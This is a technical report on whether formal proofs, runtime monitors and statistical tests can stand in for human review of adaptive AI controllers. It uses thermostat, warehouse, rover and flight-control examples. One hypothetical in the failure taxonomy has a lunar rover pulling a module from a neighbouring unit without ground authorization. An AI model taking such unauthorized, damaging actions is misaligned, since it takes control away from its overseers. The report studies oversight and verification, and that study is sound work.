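# Whether formal verification can replace unrestricted human judgment over adaptive AI controllers

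## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement in every situation that a mathematical model of the system allows. Eslami and Yu (2026) point out in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* that such methods typically treat the controller's design and goals as settled before it goes into service. An adaptive AI controller is a program that repeatedly chooses actions based on what it observes and changes its own rules or parameters while in use, so it does not fit that assumption. A common safeguard is a person who looks at what the program does and can object.

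Garrone (2026), in *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision*, asked which classes of controller failure a procedure can detect, repair locally or reject "without relying on unrestricted human-in-the-loop judgment". He asked this about controllers that consist of a finite list of rules, with written tests for failure, logs that explain the decisions, and a retest of each repaired controller on new simulated cases. The same question applies to a neural network that steers a spacecraft or a language model that operates business software. Several words in the question have more than one meaning in the literature, and the answer depends on which meaning the reader has in mind.

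### The feedback loop, and what "adaptive" adds

A household thermostat is a controller. It reads the room temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the boiler on or off. Each action affects the next reading, so engineers call this a feedback loop. Control engineers call the room and its boiler the plant, the switching rule the control law, and the switching itself the control input. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward, the corresponding terms are environment, policy and action (Hobbs and Li, 2023, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*).

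An ordinary thermostat has the same control law in February as in October. A controller can depart from this in several ways. It may tune a parameter. For example, a thermostat that measures how fast the house warms and starts the boiler earlier on cold mornings has changed one number but kept its rule. A controller may also retrain its policy, which in a neural network changes a great many numbers at once. Anyone can read those numbers, but Hobbs and Li note that their interactions are so complex that the network is in effect a black box to its user.

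A controller can also adapt by having its rules rewritten. *ReForge* (2026) uses a language model to revise the rules that choose among ready-made video streaming algorithms. In one worked example, the store of downloaded video is closer to "low" than to "high", so a rule favoring one algorithm scores 0.8, a rule favoring another scores 0.2, and the first algorithm runs. The rules stay readable, and a program can list every combination of states that no rule covers. The language model is instructed to produce the smallest adequate set of rules, because a person has to audit each one.

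Eslami and Yu give the general form. They write the controller's action as u = π_α(I; θ, ζ), where I is the information available, θ the parameters, α the control law in force out of a family of them, and ζ the goal. A further variable, c, describes how the parts of the controller connect. What matters is which of the four variables θ, α, c and ζ the system itself can change during operation:

| Level | What the system can change while running |
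|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the control law is fixed |
| 2 | Its parameters and its memory |
| 3 | Also which ready-made strategy or tool it uses |
| 4 | Also how its components connect |
| 5 | Also its goals |

A controller's level is separate from its autonomy. An ordinary thermostat is fully autonomous because it can run all winter with nobody touching it, but it is still at level 1. A proof has to cover more as the level rises, from one unchanging rule at the lowest level to a system whose structure and aims change at the highest.

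### In, on and out of the loop

Hobbs and Li distinguish three positions for the person. A person *in the loop* must approve each action before the system takes it. This suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. A person *on the loop* receives status updates and can give guidance or intervene while the system acts by itself. When the person is *out of the loop*, the system observes and acts alone, perhaps after some initial guidance. This is necessary where regular communication is impossible.

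This report uses Hobbs and Li's definitions, but usage varies. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), also has the person in the loop validate or correct an action before the system executes it. An EU expert group, whose wording *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, defines the terms more loosely. Its "in the loop" means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group considers neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Its "on the loop" includes intervention during the system's design.

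Many machines act too quickly for a person to approve each action. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, mention fuel-injector pumps, whose designers set the limits beforehand. They argue that control needs either limits defined in advance or a person judging in real time, and that where the limits are incomplete, some ongoing human oversight has to cover the gaps. They also warn that someone whose job is to approve what the computer has already determined provides only "a veneer of human oversight".

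A person's position in the loop does not determine how much judgment that person exercises. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure that judgment using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that may pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle, here the human), and carry on with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to halt the machine does not count towards this.

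Their example is a route planner in a car. If it presents one route for the driver to accept or reject, it makes no real query, and they call the arrangement trivial monitoring. If it presents several routes and follows the driver's choice, it makes one real query, at the end. If driver and machine work out the journey together, from where and when to travel down to the number of stops, the number of real queries has no preset limit, and this is involved interaction. The boundary is less sharp in practice than in the mathematics. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ routes, about a million, but a driver who can answer twenty questions could not read a list that long.

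Garrone's abstract does not define "unrestricted". This report interprets *unrestricted human judgment* as review in which a person may be asked about any decision, at any time, and may apply any criterion. Involved interaction is the closest to this. A more restricted arrangement has a person answer set questions at set points. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), a case study of language-model agents that repair broken software tests, proposes one in which the agents get six or seven attempts at a repair and a failure that still has not converged goes to human review. Passing a defined question to a person like this is called *escalation*. A procedure that escalates can do without unrestricted judgment and still depend on people, so the question is narrower than whether machines can do without people.

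Chiodo and colleagues set up their model in a way that already raises an objection to replacing the human reviewer. They argue that the person is there because the developer could not write the answer down. A developer who knew how the person would arrive at an answer could program it. In those terms, Garrone's question is how many of the decisions that now go to a reviewer could have been settled earlier, in writing and in a form that a machine can check. A written condition of that kind on a controller's behavior is called a *requirement*, or specification.

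### Three strengths of evidence that share one name

Afoud and Wu (2026) observe in *VReAct* that papers on AI agents use "verification" to mean self-critique, confidence estimates, the reranking of candidate answers, or formal proof. Three kinds of evidence matter for adaptive controllers, and they support very different claims. Suppose a thermostat must never let the room exceed 26 °C.

A *proof* covers every behavior that a model allows. The *environment model* must describe the controlled system and its surroundings, here the boiler's output, the rate at which the house loses heat and the range of outdoor temperatures. A common technique is *model checking*, which *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011) describes as building a finite model of a system and checking whether the desired property holds in it. The result covers all the weather in the model, including weather that has never occurred,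 but not the effects of a second heater that the model omits. It also applies only to the controller that the engineer modeled, so someone or something must repeat the check after the controller adapts, which is called *re-verification*.

A *runtime check* examines only the execution in progress. For example, a monitor reads the actual temperatures in a house and reports when one exceeds 26 °C. It needs no model of the house, but it cannot show what the temperatures will be tomorrow. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) recommends such monitoring as a complement to proof for agents that learn new rules, because some of their properties are difficult or impossible to check fully in advance, even if the proof is repeated after each round of learning. Afoud and Wu classify their own checks as runtime checks and claim no formal guarantee for them.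 They note that a fixed check returns the same verdict every time but accepts any output with an error its condition does not cover.

A *statistical test*, such as Garrone's retest on fresh simulations, runs the controller on sample cases and counts the failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A hundred runs without a failure therefore support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the controller fails less than about 3 percent of the time, provided that the samples resemble the conditions of use. That may be enough for an inventory system. For civil aircraft electronics, Hobbs and Li cite a required rate of catastrophic faults on the order of 10⁻⁹. If we read that as a rate per run, sampling alone would need about three billion runs without a failure.

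Koohestani argues in *AgentGuard* that the useful question for AI agents is now how probable failure is within given constraints, rather than whether the system will fail. That may well be the realistic standard for a language model, but it is weaker than a proof. Readers cannot tell from a report that a controller has "passed verification" whether its developers have a proof or an estimate of how likely it is to fail.

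### Six kinds of failure

The following grouping is this reference's own. It sorts failures by what a checking procedure would need in order to catch them.

A *limit violation* is an action or state that breaks a written requirement, such as a room reaching 27 °C when the limit is 26 °C. An *adaptation failure* occurs when an update removes a property the controller had. Garrone deliberately caused one in a simulated inventory controller by deleting a smoothing rule, which made the orders volatile. A *requirement failure* occurs when a requirement is wrong, missing or impossible to meet. For example, a thermostat that never switches the boiler on can satisfy "never above 26 °C" and still let the pipes freeze.

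A scenario in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) illustrates the other three. A rover looks after an outpost near the Moon's south pole, and a circuit breaker trips because a power module has failed. The inventory record lists a spare in storage, but the spare does not work. A plan that relies on the record suffers an *assumption failure*, meaning that the real system, sensors or surroundings differ from the environment model. Some of the rover's actions can also fail silently, and only a physical inspection afterwards reveals whether they worked. If the record a monitor checks is the same whether or not an action worked, this is an *unobserved failure*, which the monitor cannot detect. A neighboring unit that is under power has working modules, but pulling one out permanently damages its connector, and flight rules require authorization from the ground. A rover that pulled the module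 anyway would commit an *authority failure*, meaning an action, or a change of goal, without the approval of someone entitled to give it. The signal delay and the controllers' review take about five minutes, and Earth may sink below the horizon before the job is finished.

These kinds of failure overlap because some are defined by their cause and others by their effect. For example, a temperature sensor in a cold draft is an assumption failure, and the overheated room that results is a limit violation.

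*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) has a related scheme of eight classes for agents in business workflows. In six, the checking program has access to the proposed action and the case record and must choose a response. In the other two, the record has become unreliable or the action happens where the program cannot observe it. The scheme includes failures of authority but leaves out obligations that the policy never encoded, which is reasonable for a paper about enforcing a policy. Those obligations have to count here, because proofs, runtime checks and statistical tests all measure a controller against the written requirement and so cannot detect what the requirement omits.

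### Human review as the bottleneck in industry

Garrone's paper starts from the complaint that companies can demonstrate capable agents but cannot put them to work, because they lack adequate means of checking the output. The evidence for this "capability–deployment verification gap" comes from *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, May 2026), an interview study with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. The researchers rated each company by the most advanced practice in its production work, on a scale from 0 (employees using AI tools on their own) to 5 (agents that monitor and repair software by themselves). Seven companies were at level 1, with AI assistants. Four were at level 2, where agents carry out bounded tasks such as code review or log analysis, and one was at level 3, where several agents delegate work to each other. None reached level 4 or 5.

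In four of the twelve, experiments had gone further than production use. One company under safety regulation had built a group of agents that broke malfunction scenarios into parts, assessed how severe each was and drew up a table of requirements. Safety-related use required documented limits on the tool's behavior, which the company could not supply because the system's output varies from run to run.

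These companies relied on human review. Every level 2 company required a person at least to verify the output, and one required two evaluators for code review. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues conclude that this review becomes harder to scale as the volume of generated output grows. Two participants said that for complex or niche tasks, writing code from scratch was quicker than evaluating and debugging the generated version line by line. Tests and static analysis, which examines code without running it, reduced the errors they could detect, but they could not establish that the code did what its developers intended.

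The study is small and relies on participants' own reports. The researchers recruited through professional networks that favored people already familiar with AI, and seven of the twelve companies were large. The study also concerns software development, where a reviewer can usually take an afternoon over a decision. A fuel pump or a rover out of contact with Earth does not allow that. The study therefore cannot show how common the bottleneck is or what form it takes with physical controllers. It does show fairly precisely where the difficulty lay for these companies. They had no scalable automatic substitute for the reviewer on tasks whose acceptance criteria nobody could reduce to running the code, testing it or applying fixed rules.

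## Turning human judgment into requirements a machine can check

A human reviewer can reject a decision without being able to state the rule behind the rejection, but a program needs that rule in writing, along with descriptions of the controller and its environment. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list the inputs of a formal check as a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ that the system should have. The verifier, the program that does the checking, returns yes or no, and usually supports a no with a counterexample, a run in which the system violates Φ.

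### The system, the environment and the requirement

Suppose a controller buys stock for a warehouse. Every Monday it counts the stock and orders enough to bring the total up to 300 units. This rule is S. E is the assumption that weekly sales are between 80 and 120 units and that each order arrives before that week's sales begin. Φ is the requirement that stock never falls below 150. The proof is that the warehouse holds at least 300 units after each delivery and a week's sales remove at most 120, so at least 180 remain, regardless of the sequence of busy and quiet weeks.

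If deliveries take one week longer than E allows, the controller orders the same missing units twice, because it does not count goods in transit. Starting from 200 units in stock and 100 on the way, weekly sales of 120 for three weeks, 80 for the next three and 120 for two more bring the stock down to 80. The proof contains no mistake, and neither S nor Φ has changed. This is an assumption failure caused by one wrong line in the environment model.

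Learned controllers make all three inputs harder to write, as Seshia and colleagues explain with the example of a self-driving car. S may be a neural network that changes as it learns, so engineers must either cover its future versions in the proof or verify it again after it changes. For E, it may be impossible even to name every relevant variable in rush-hour city traffic. To be safe, an engineer can write a very permissive E, which includes more behavior than real traffic could produce, but then the verifier reports so many impossible accidents that its results are useless. Φ is hard to write because nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian against which to check the car's pedestrian recognition.

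They avoid the last problem by writing the requirement for the whole car. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to formalize and does not mention the recognition software. They also propose working out which assumptions about the surroundings the proof depends on, and choosing ones that the car can monitor as it drives. In the warehouse, the equivalent would be a check that each order arrived on time. By 2017 they could extract such assumptions only in simple cases. The whole-car requirement still depends on perception, because a car that fails to detect an object records the road as empty.

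### Four forms of requirement

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, collects the ways in which engineers state safety. They include regions that the system must stay inside, goals that it must reach while avoiding hazards, and statistics such as miles driven without an accident. Many of these conditions use temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "now or at some later point". For the warehouse, the main forms look like this:

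| Form | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | □(stock ≥ 150) | Stock never falls below 150 |
| Eventual event | □(stock < 180 → ◇(stock ≥ 200)) | Whenever stock falls below 180, it later recovers to 200 |
| Probability bound | P(stock < 150 at some time this year) ≤ 0.01 | The chance of falling below 150 this year is at most 1 percent |
| Relation between two runs | sales ≤ sales′ → order ≤ order′ | If demand rises, the order must not fall |

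The form of a requirement affects what evidence can show whether the controller meets it. A single bad week is enough to show that the controller has broken a limit. If the requirement is that stock eventually recovers, no finite record can disprove it, because the recovery might still come next week. Engineers who want to monitor such a requirement usually add a deadline, which turns it into a limit. To check a probability bound, E has to include how likely each level of sales is, as well as the range of 80 to 120. The log of one warehouse cannot show whether a relation between two runs holds, because the same week never happens twice with different sales, so the tester has to run two copies of the controller side by side.

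Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, did this with three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Pensieve picks the quality of a video stream, CMARS allocates radio capacity to groups of users on a mobile network, and Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data. The general formula is

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

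for every input x in the operating range and every change s within set bounds. Here π is the controller's policy and d a tolerance. If f measures how far the second output lies below the first, and s can only raise one chosen input, the formula means that raising this input must not lower the output by more than d. If f is the absolute difference and s is any small disturbance, it means that noise must not move the output by more than d.

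To check such a relation on a controller with a fixed menu of actions, the software lists every pair of actions that would break it. Pensieve has six quality levels, and six pairs break the rule that a faster connection must not bring a much worse picture. For each pair, a solver searches for an input that makes the two copies of the controller choose those two actions. If no such input exists for any pair, the relation holds over the whole range. A search that runs for ten minutes without a result counts as "unknown".

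The solvers settled most of the Pensieve queries when each input could vary over 60 to 80 percent of its range, and fewer as that share rose to 100 percent. Aurora satisfied all three of its relations over 70 percent of each input's range. Over the full range, one solver found a violation of each relation, while the other two ran out of time. In one CMARS counterexample, a change of 0.001 in inputs scaled from 0 to 1 raised the allocation from 3 units to 29 in a nearly idle network. The researchers think standard evaluation is unlikely to reveal such cases.

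Pensieve's violations became rarer with training, but some queries that a solver had proved safe became unsafe after more training. A version of Pensieve with about 27,000 parameters left the solver with roughly 45 percent fewer unresolved queries than one with about 103,000, at almost the same performance. Both networks are tiny by current standards, so the method's success here is weak evidence that it would work on large ones.

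Experts used their judgment to choose this study's relations and tolerances before any solver ran. The tolerances are generous. Pensieve can drop by two of its six quality levels even when the connection gets faster and still pass, and the larger CMARS controller can shift its allocation by 15 units. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a network with a constant output trivially satisfies relations of this kind, although it is useless as a controller.

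### From "it overreacts" to a number

Suppose the warehouse manager looks at a different purchasing controller's orders and says it overreacts. She is thinking of a time when sales, normally 100 a week, rose to 110 for one week. The controller ordered 160, then 60, before returning to its usual 100.

To check for this, an engineer has to choose a quantity to measure, a period to measure it over and a limit. The obvious quantity is the change in the order from one week to the next. Let V be the average size of that change over eight weeks. In the episode, the order changed by 60, 100 and 40 and stayed the same in the other five weeks, so V = 200/8 = 25. In the months the manager was happy with, V stayed below 15. The engineer sets the limit at 20 and writes □(V ≤ 20), which means that V must never exceed 20.

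The bound catches the episode the manager complained about. But suppose the controller responds to one slightly busy week by raising its order by 15 units every week for eight weeks, until it is buying 220 units a week for sales of 100. V is only 15, so the controller passes the check. This is a false admission, because the manager would call it the same overreaction, only slower. The bound can also produce a false block. Suppose a customer announces a one-time purchase of 200 extra units, and the controller orders 300 for that week and 100 for the next. V rises to 50 and the check fails, although the manager would have placed exactly that order herself.

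A better bound compares changes in orders with changes in sales. Let R be the sum of the weekly changes in orders divided by the sum of the weekly changes in sales, over the same eight weeks, and require R ≤ 2. The original episode scores 200/20 = 10 and the slow climb scores 120/20 = 6, so both fail. The one-time purchase scores 400/400 = 1 and passes. All three results now match the manager's judgments.

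The check still gets other cases wrong. If a controller orders 100 units every week while sales drop to 60, R = 0 even though the surplus grows by 40 units a week. The engineer can deal with that by adding a separate limit on stock. A supplier's one-week holiday is harder to handle. A sensible controller orders 200 units beforehand so that it can order none the following week. Sales have not changed, so no finite R exists and the controller fails the check. Any bound computed only from sales and order records must treat this order like an unexplained jump of the same size, because those records do not include the supplier's calendar. Someone has to recognize that the check needs the calendar as an input.

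Formal verification can help find such cases, including ones the manager might not have thought of. The controller in the first example, which tops the stock up to 300, orders each week what the warehouse sold the week before. If sales alternate between 80 and 120, its V is 40. A verifier asked to prove V ≤ 20 would return that run as a counterexample, but a person would have to decide what to change. The controller may need to smooth its orders, E may be too permissive because real sales never alternate like that, or V may be a poor measure of overreaction.

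### The dispute over how much of the world anyone can specify

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for powerful AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the AI system safe relative to both. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach as a research direction but describes the necessary world models as still "challenging to construct".

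Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, does not expect formal verification to provide strong guarantees in the near term. His basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and a world model only approximates the world. He also argues that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years, but a leading 2022 simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Data on the starting conditions would also be missing. He grants that AI will help prove theorems, but expects major help with modeling only from a superintelligence, if at all. He adds that a buyer who has a proof about a machine cannot easily tell whether the machine they received is the one the proof describes.

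Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify the landing software against internal bugs. That guarantee did not cover a broken transistor or the descent itself. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 percent of the risk of failure.

A commenter under the post objected that Dickson had attacked a broader claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. Their examples are narrower than proving arbitrary DNA harmless, such as a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Other defenders of the approach stress that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify whatever system they happen to find. Bridge builders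 already follow design rules with known ranges of validity, and a program could check a new design against those rules. Some proofs also need no simulation. For example, conservation of energy limits how far an ideal spring can ever swing, so nobody has to compute its path.

Skeptics answer that designing a system for verification helps much more with checking what the system does than with checking how it might affect everything else. A programmer can prove that a machine never runs two motors against each other. But even stating the requirement that a program never trigger an unknown flaw in somebody else's database is far harder, because the requirement would have to describe all the ways other systems can break.

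Whether formal verification can replace human judgment depends mainly on the requirement. People can list and measure stock levels, room temperatures and distances between vehicles, so Dickson's argument about simulating human bodies has little force for controllers of these quantities. His point about approximate models still applies in full, as the late delivery showed. For a requirement such as "cause no harm", the skeptics have the better case, because nobody on either side has expressed it as a formula.

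Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further than Dickson and argues that the limits on specifying correct behavior are theoretical as well as practical. Young bases this in part on the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behavior. Even simplified forms of that problem are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves them quickly in every case. That result alone would not rule out useful checks, because not every instance of an NP-complete problem is hard, and engineers routinely solve large ones.

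Work since Dickson's post has made proofs easier to get but has not closed the gap he described. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes planning with a world model that is itself a verified program. If the program reproduces the declared rules exactly, planning through it adds no error, and any remaining errors lie "entirely in the specification and in perception". The paper supports verified models, but this conclusion is close to the complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis. The speaker argues that a proof relative to a world model moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

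The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing research along these lines with £59 million through its *Safeguarded AI* program, one stated aim of which is to make AI safe to use in domains that now require a human in the loop. The program has changed course twice. ARIA (2025) called off its search for a dedicated machine-learning team shortly before applications closed, because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary abilities. It then canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, and its revised plan of May 2026 concentrates on verification tools and cybersecurity. ARIA attributes this change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, and does not cite difficulty in specifying physical systems. As a result, the program's main demonstrations will now come from software, where the environment is easier to specify.

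One of the earlier projects deals with medicine supply chains, which are similar to the warehouse but larger. Before anyone could verify anything, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

### When the proof succeeds and the requirement is wrong

Language models can now draft requirements. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on 1,403 short C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Each language model received the task description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification for it. A verifier then checked the program against that specification. If the specification is faithful to the task, a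 wrong program should fail this check.

Some wrong programs passed because their specifications were either *weak* or *misled*. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the program returns the first number. A weak specification requires only that the result be in the list, which is true of the first number. A misled specification copies the bug and requires the result to be the first number. In both cases, the verifier correctly proves that the wrong program meets its specification.

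More elaborate prompting did not fully fix this, even when the model worked out the requirement before it saw the code. Wang and colleagues also found that HoarePrompt, a method in which a language model reasons about a program in ordinary language, was better than the formal specifications at predicting whether the program did its task. So although a formal proof is the strongest kind of evidence that a program meets its specification, it was weaker evidence than the language model's reasoning that the program did its task. Contest problems come with precise task descriptions and test cases. The difficulty is likely to be greater for human judgments about a controller, such as "it overreacts", which come with neither.

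Drafted specifications can also be too strict. One task in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) was to return the first of the longest strings in a list. The model's specification compiled, but a logical error ruled out lists in which that string occurs twice. A correct program therefore fails on the list "a", "a", and improving the prover cannot help. Similarly, the bound on V blocked the manager's one-time purchase although nothing was wrong with it.

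For controllers, the more relevant language is TLA+, which engineers use to describe how systems with many interacting parts behave over time. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on 205 specifications. Models specialized in programming consistently did worse than general ones, apparently because they carried over habits from ordinary code. Models also have only a few hundred public TLA+ modules to learn from.

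Because a specification can't be tested by running it, *Spec-Harness* (2026) tests it against examples. The method scores separately whether a specification accepts behavior known to be right and whether it rejects behavior known to be wrong. Given the manager's verdicts on the slow climb and the one-time purchase, the same procedure would have exposed both faults of the bound on V. The contest programs came with known correct answers, but a test for a purchasing controller has to use the manager's verdicts instead. If the language model that drafts the bound also supplied those verdicts, the test would only check the model's guesses against its other guesses.

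This step therefore leaves requirement failures to people. Only someone who knows what the orders are for can notice that V was the wrong quantity, or that nobody wrote a limit on surplus stock. This is separate from the argument that only people may set a controller's goals. The manager can look for these failures without watching every order. She can judge sample cases and any counterexamples the verifier returns, and an engineer can check each new version of the bound against her verdicts. She will have to look again when the business changes. If the warehouse starts to sell fresh food, half the stock may spoil at a level she approved last year, and the controller will still pass every check.

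## Proofs made before deployment, and what adaptation does to them

Even when everyone accepts a requirement, the engineers still have to show that the controller meets it. They cannot check each decision separately, because in a feedback loop every action changes the situation in which the controller makes its next choice. If the controller also changes while it runs, the proof has to hold for every version it might become.

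### Computing every state the system can reach

Take an air conditioner that can both heat and cool. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm, with negative numbers for too cold. When the machine is off, a tenth of the difference disappears each hour. The machine adds a change u, so

x_next = 0.9x + u, with u = −kx.

The number k sets how strongly the machine corrects the room's temperature. The controller adapts by changing k, as often as every hour, but only between 0 and 0.5. The room must always stay within 2.5 degrees of its target temperature.

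Engineers can check such a loop with *reachability analysis*, which calculates with whole sets of states where a simulation would follow a single run:

1. Choose the set of starting states. Here the room starts between 1 and 2 degrees too warm.
2. Bound the controller's output over that set. With k at most 0.5, u lies between −1 and 0.
3. Compute the set of states one step later. Since 0.9x lies between 0.9 and 1.8, adding u gives a range from −0.1 to 1.8.
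4. Compare the new set with the limit, then return to step 2 and repeat.

The calculation ends when a set includes an unsafe state or when a new set lies inside the ones already covered. In the second case, all later steps add no new states, so the proof holds for them too.

The range in step 3 is wider than it needs to be. A room that is 1 degree too warm can drop to 0.4 in an hour but never to −0.1. The −0.1 comes from combining the natural cooling of a room at 1 degree with the machine's response to a room at 2 degrees. This error grows with each step. After four hours the computed range runs from about −2.6 to 2.7, which breaks the limit, even though every real room is at most 1.3 degrees too warm by then. The correct verdict is "unknown", because the tool has found neither a proof nor a real run that breaks the limit.

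One remedy is to split the starting set into 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2 and treat each part separately, which raises the lower bound after one hour from −0.1 to 0.15. Tracking how u depends on x works better here. Substituting u = −kx gives x_next = (0.9 − k)x, so the difference is multiplied by a factor between 0.4 and 0.9, and the range after one hour is exactly 0.4 to 1.8.

### Covering unlimited time

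With that factor, a room that starts within 2 degrees of its setting is within 1.8 degrees an hour later, so it can never leave the 2-degree band. The band is an *invariant*, a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe one, and that no step can leave. The warehouse proof in the previous section also relied on an invariant, since at least 180 units remained each week whatever had happened the week before.

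An invariant shows that the system stays out of trouble. To show that it also settles down, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the room, V = x² works:

V_next = (0.9 − k)²x² ≤ 0.81x²

V therefore falls by at least 19 percent an hour. The argument does not depend on how the controller picks k or how often it changes k, so one proof covers every permitted adaptation. The room would settle whether the learning algorithm was a large neural network or a random number generator.

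The guarantee can fail outside the permitted range. At k = 2, the factor is −1.1, so a room that is 1 degree too warm becomes 1.1 degrees too cold, then 1.21 degrees too warm, and the swings keep growing.

The restriction on k can also prevent the controller from adapting when it needs to. Suppose somebody installs equipment that gives off more heat as it warms up, and the difference now grows by 60 percent an hour when the machine is off. Even at k = 0.5, the difference grows by 10 percent an hour. A k of 1.2 would shrink it, but that value is outside the range that made the proof possible. Only an engineer who had foreseen the change could have chosen a better range.

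### Two good settings can make a bad controller

It is tempting to let a controller switch among settings that engineers have verified one by one. This is not enough once the state has more than one number in it. Let the state be a pair (p, q), and let the controller have two settings with these matrices:

| Setting | Matrix | Effect of one step |
|---|---|---|
| A | [[0, 2], [0, 0]] | p becomes 2q, q becomes 0 |
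| B | [[0, 0], [2, 0]] | p becomes 0, q becomes 2p |

Each setting is stable by itself, since any state reaches (0, 0) in two steps under A alone or B alone. But if the controller starts at (1, 0) and alternates between the settings, beginning with B, the state goes to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), then (16, 0). It grows by a factor of 4 every two steps and passes 1,000 after ten steps. An engineer who verified A and B separately would have two valid proofs, but the alternating controller would still be unstable. Re-verification after each change would also miss this if it examined only the new setting.

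The remedy is a *common Lyapunov function*, a single V that falls under every setting. In the room example, x² did this for every k from 0 to 0.5. If the 2s in the matrices were 0.5s, p² + q² would work, because either setting would cut it to a quarter or less at each step. The actual matrices have no common Lyapunov function, because V cannot fall at every step while the state keeps growing. The engineer then has to redesign the settings or restrict the switching. Holding each setting for at least two steps would be enough, because the state would reach zero before the next switch.

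### What aviation learned from adaptive flight control

Aircraft designers faced these problems long before large neural networks existed. The X-15, an American rocket plane, flew in both dense air and almost none, so the same movement of a control surface could have a large effect or hardly any. According to NASA's *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, only one aircraft in the program, X-15-3, had both advanced pilot displays and an adaptive flight control system. On November 15, 1967, it went out of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, was killed.

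A NASA timeline places the adaptive controller's failure late in the crash sequence, although engineers often cite the crash as a failure of adaptive control. Adams reported that the controls felt "squirrelly", and 22 seconds later that he was in a spin. The plane came out of the spin after three turns, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive system went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at 26 degrees per second, which NASA gives as their maximum speed. The oscillation therefore did not start the spin, though it may have prevented a recovery.

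A stability proof that assumes the control surfaces can move instantly does not apply once they reach their maximum speed. Engineers already knew of this problem during development, before flight, when they encountered the actuator rate limits listed in NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System*. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the accident's circumstances in a detailed simulation and used the lessons to produce a design they describe as provably correct.

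In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (2010), Tiwari reported that fully automatic verification tools could handle only small designs and that even five variables were sometimes too many. He studied a controller meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable, a type NASA had tested on a modified F-15. In this design, a conventional controller uses a model of the undamaged aircraft, and a neural network adds a correction to cancel the effect of the damage.

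Tiwari made the search for a proof manageable by fixing its form in advance. He required a Lyapunov-like function

V = e² + b·s²

where e is the error in one rotation rate, s is that error accumulated over time, and b is a number for a solver to find. The solver returned b = 10. A function found this way also serves as a certificate, because someone else can check that V falls without trusting the tool that found it.

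The first result was that if the network's correction always stays within 1 unit of the true effect of the damage, the error always comes back to within 1 unit. This holds for any initial weights and any type of damage, but the condition amounts to assuming that the network has learned well enough. A second result dropped the condition and showed that the error keeps returning, at least in the limit, to within about 22 percent of the network's inaccuracy, so the permitted error is large if the network is badly wrong. To show that the weights stay bounded, Tiwari had to assume that the damage does not change and that the functions the network combines stay constant. He called the second assumption a strong one.

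He also examined recursive least squares, a learning method that other adaptive controllers use to estimate how the damaged aircraft responds. He constructed a case in which the estimate never improves because the incoming measurements carry no information about its error. With 0.1 percent random variation in the data, the estimate was still 10 percent off after 10,000 updates. One of the flight controllers he was analyzing used the method in almost exactly this situation. He found the problem while trying to define correct learning, before he had proved anything about it.

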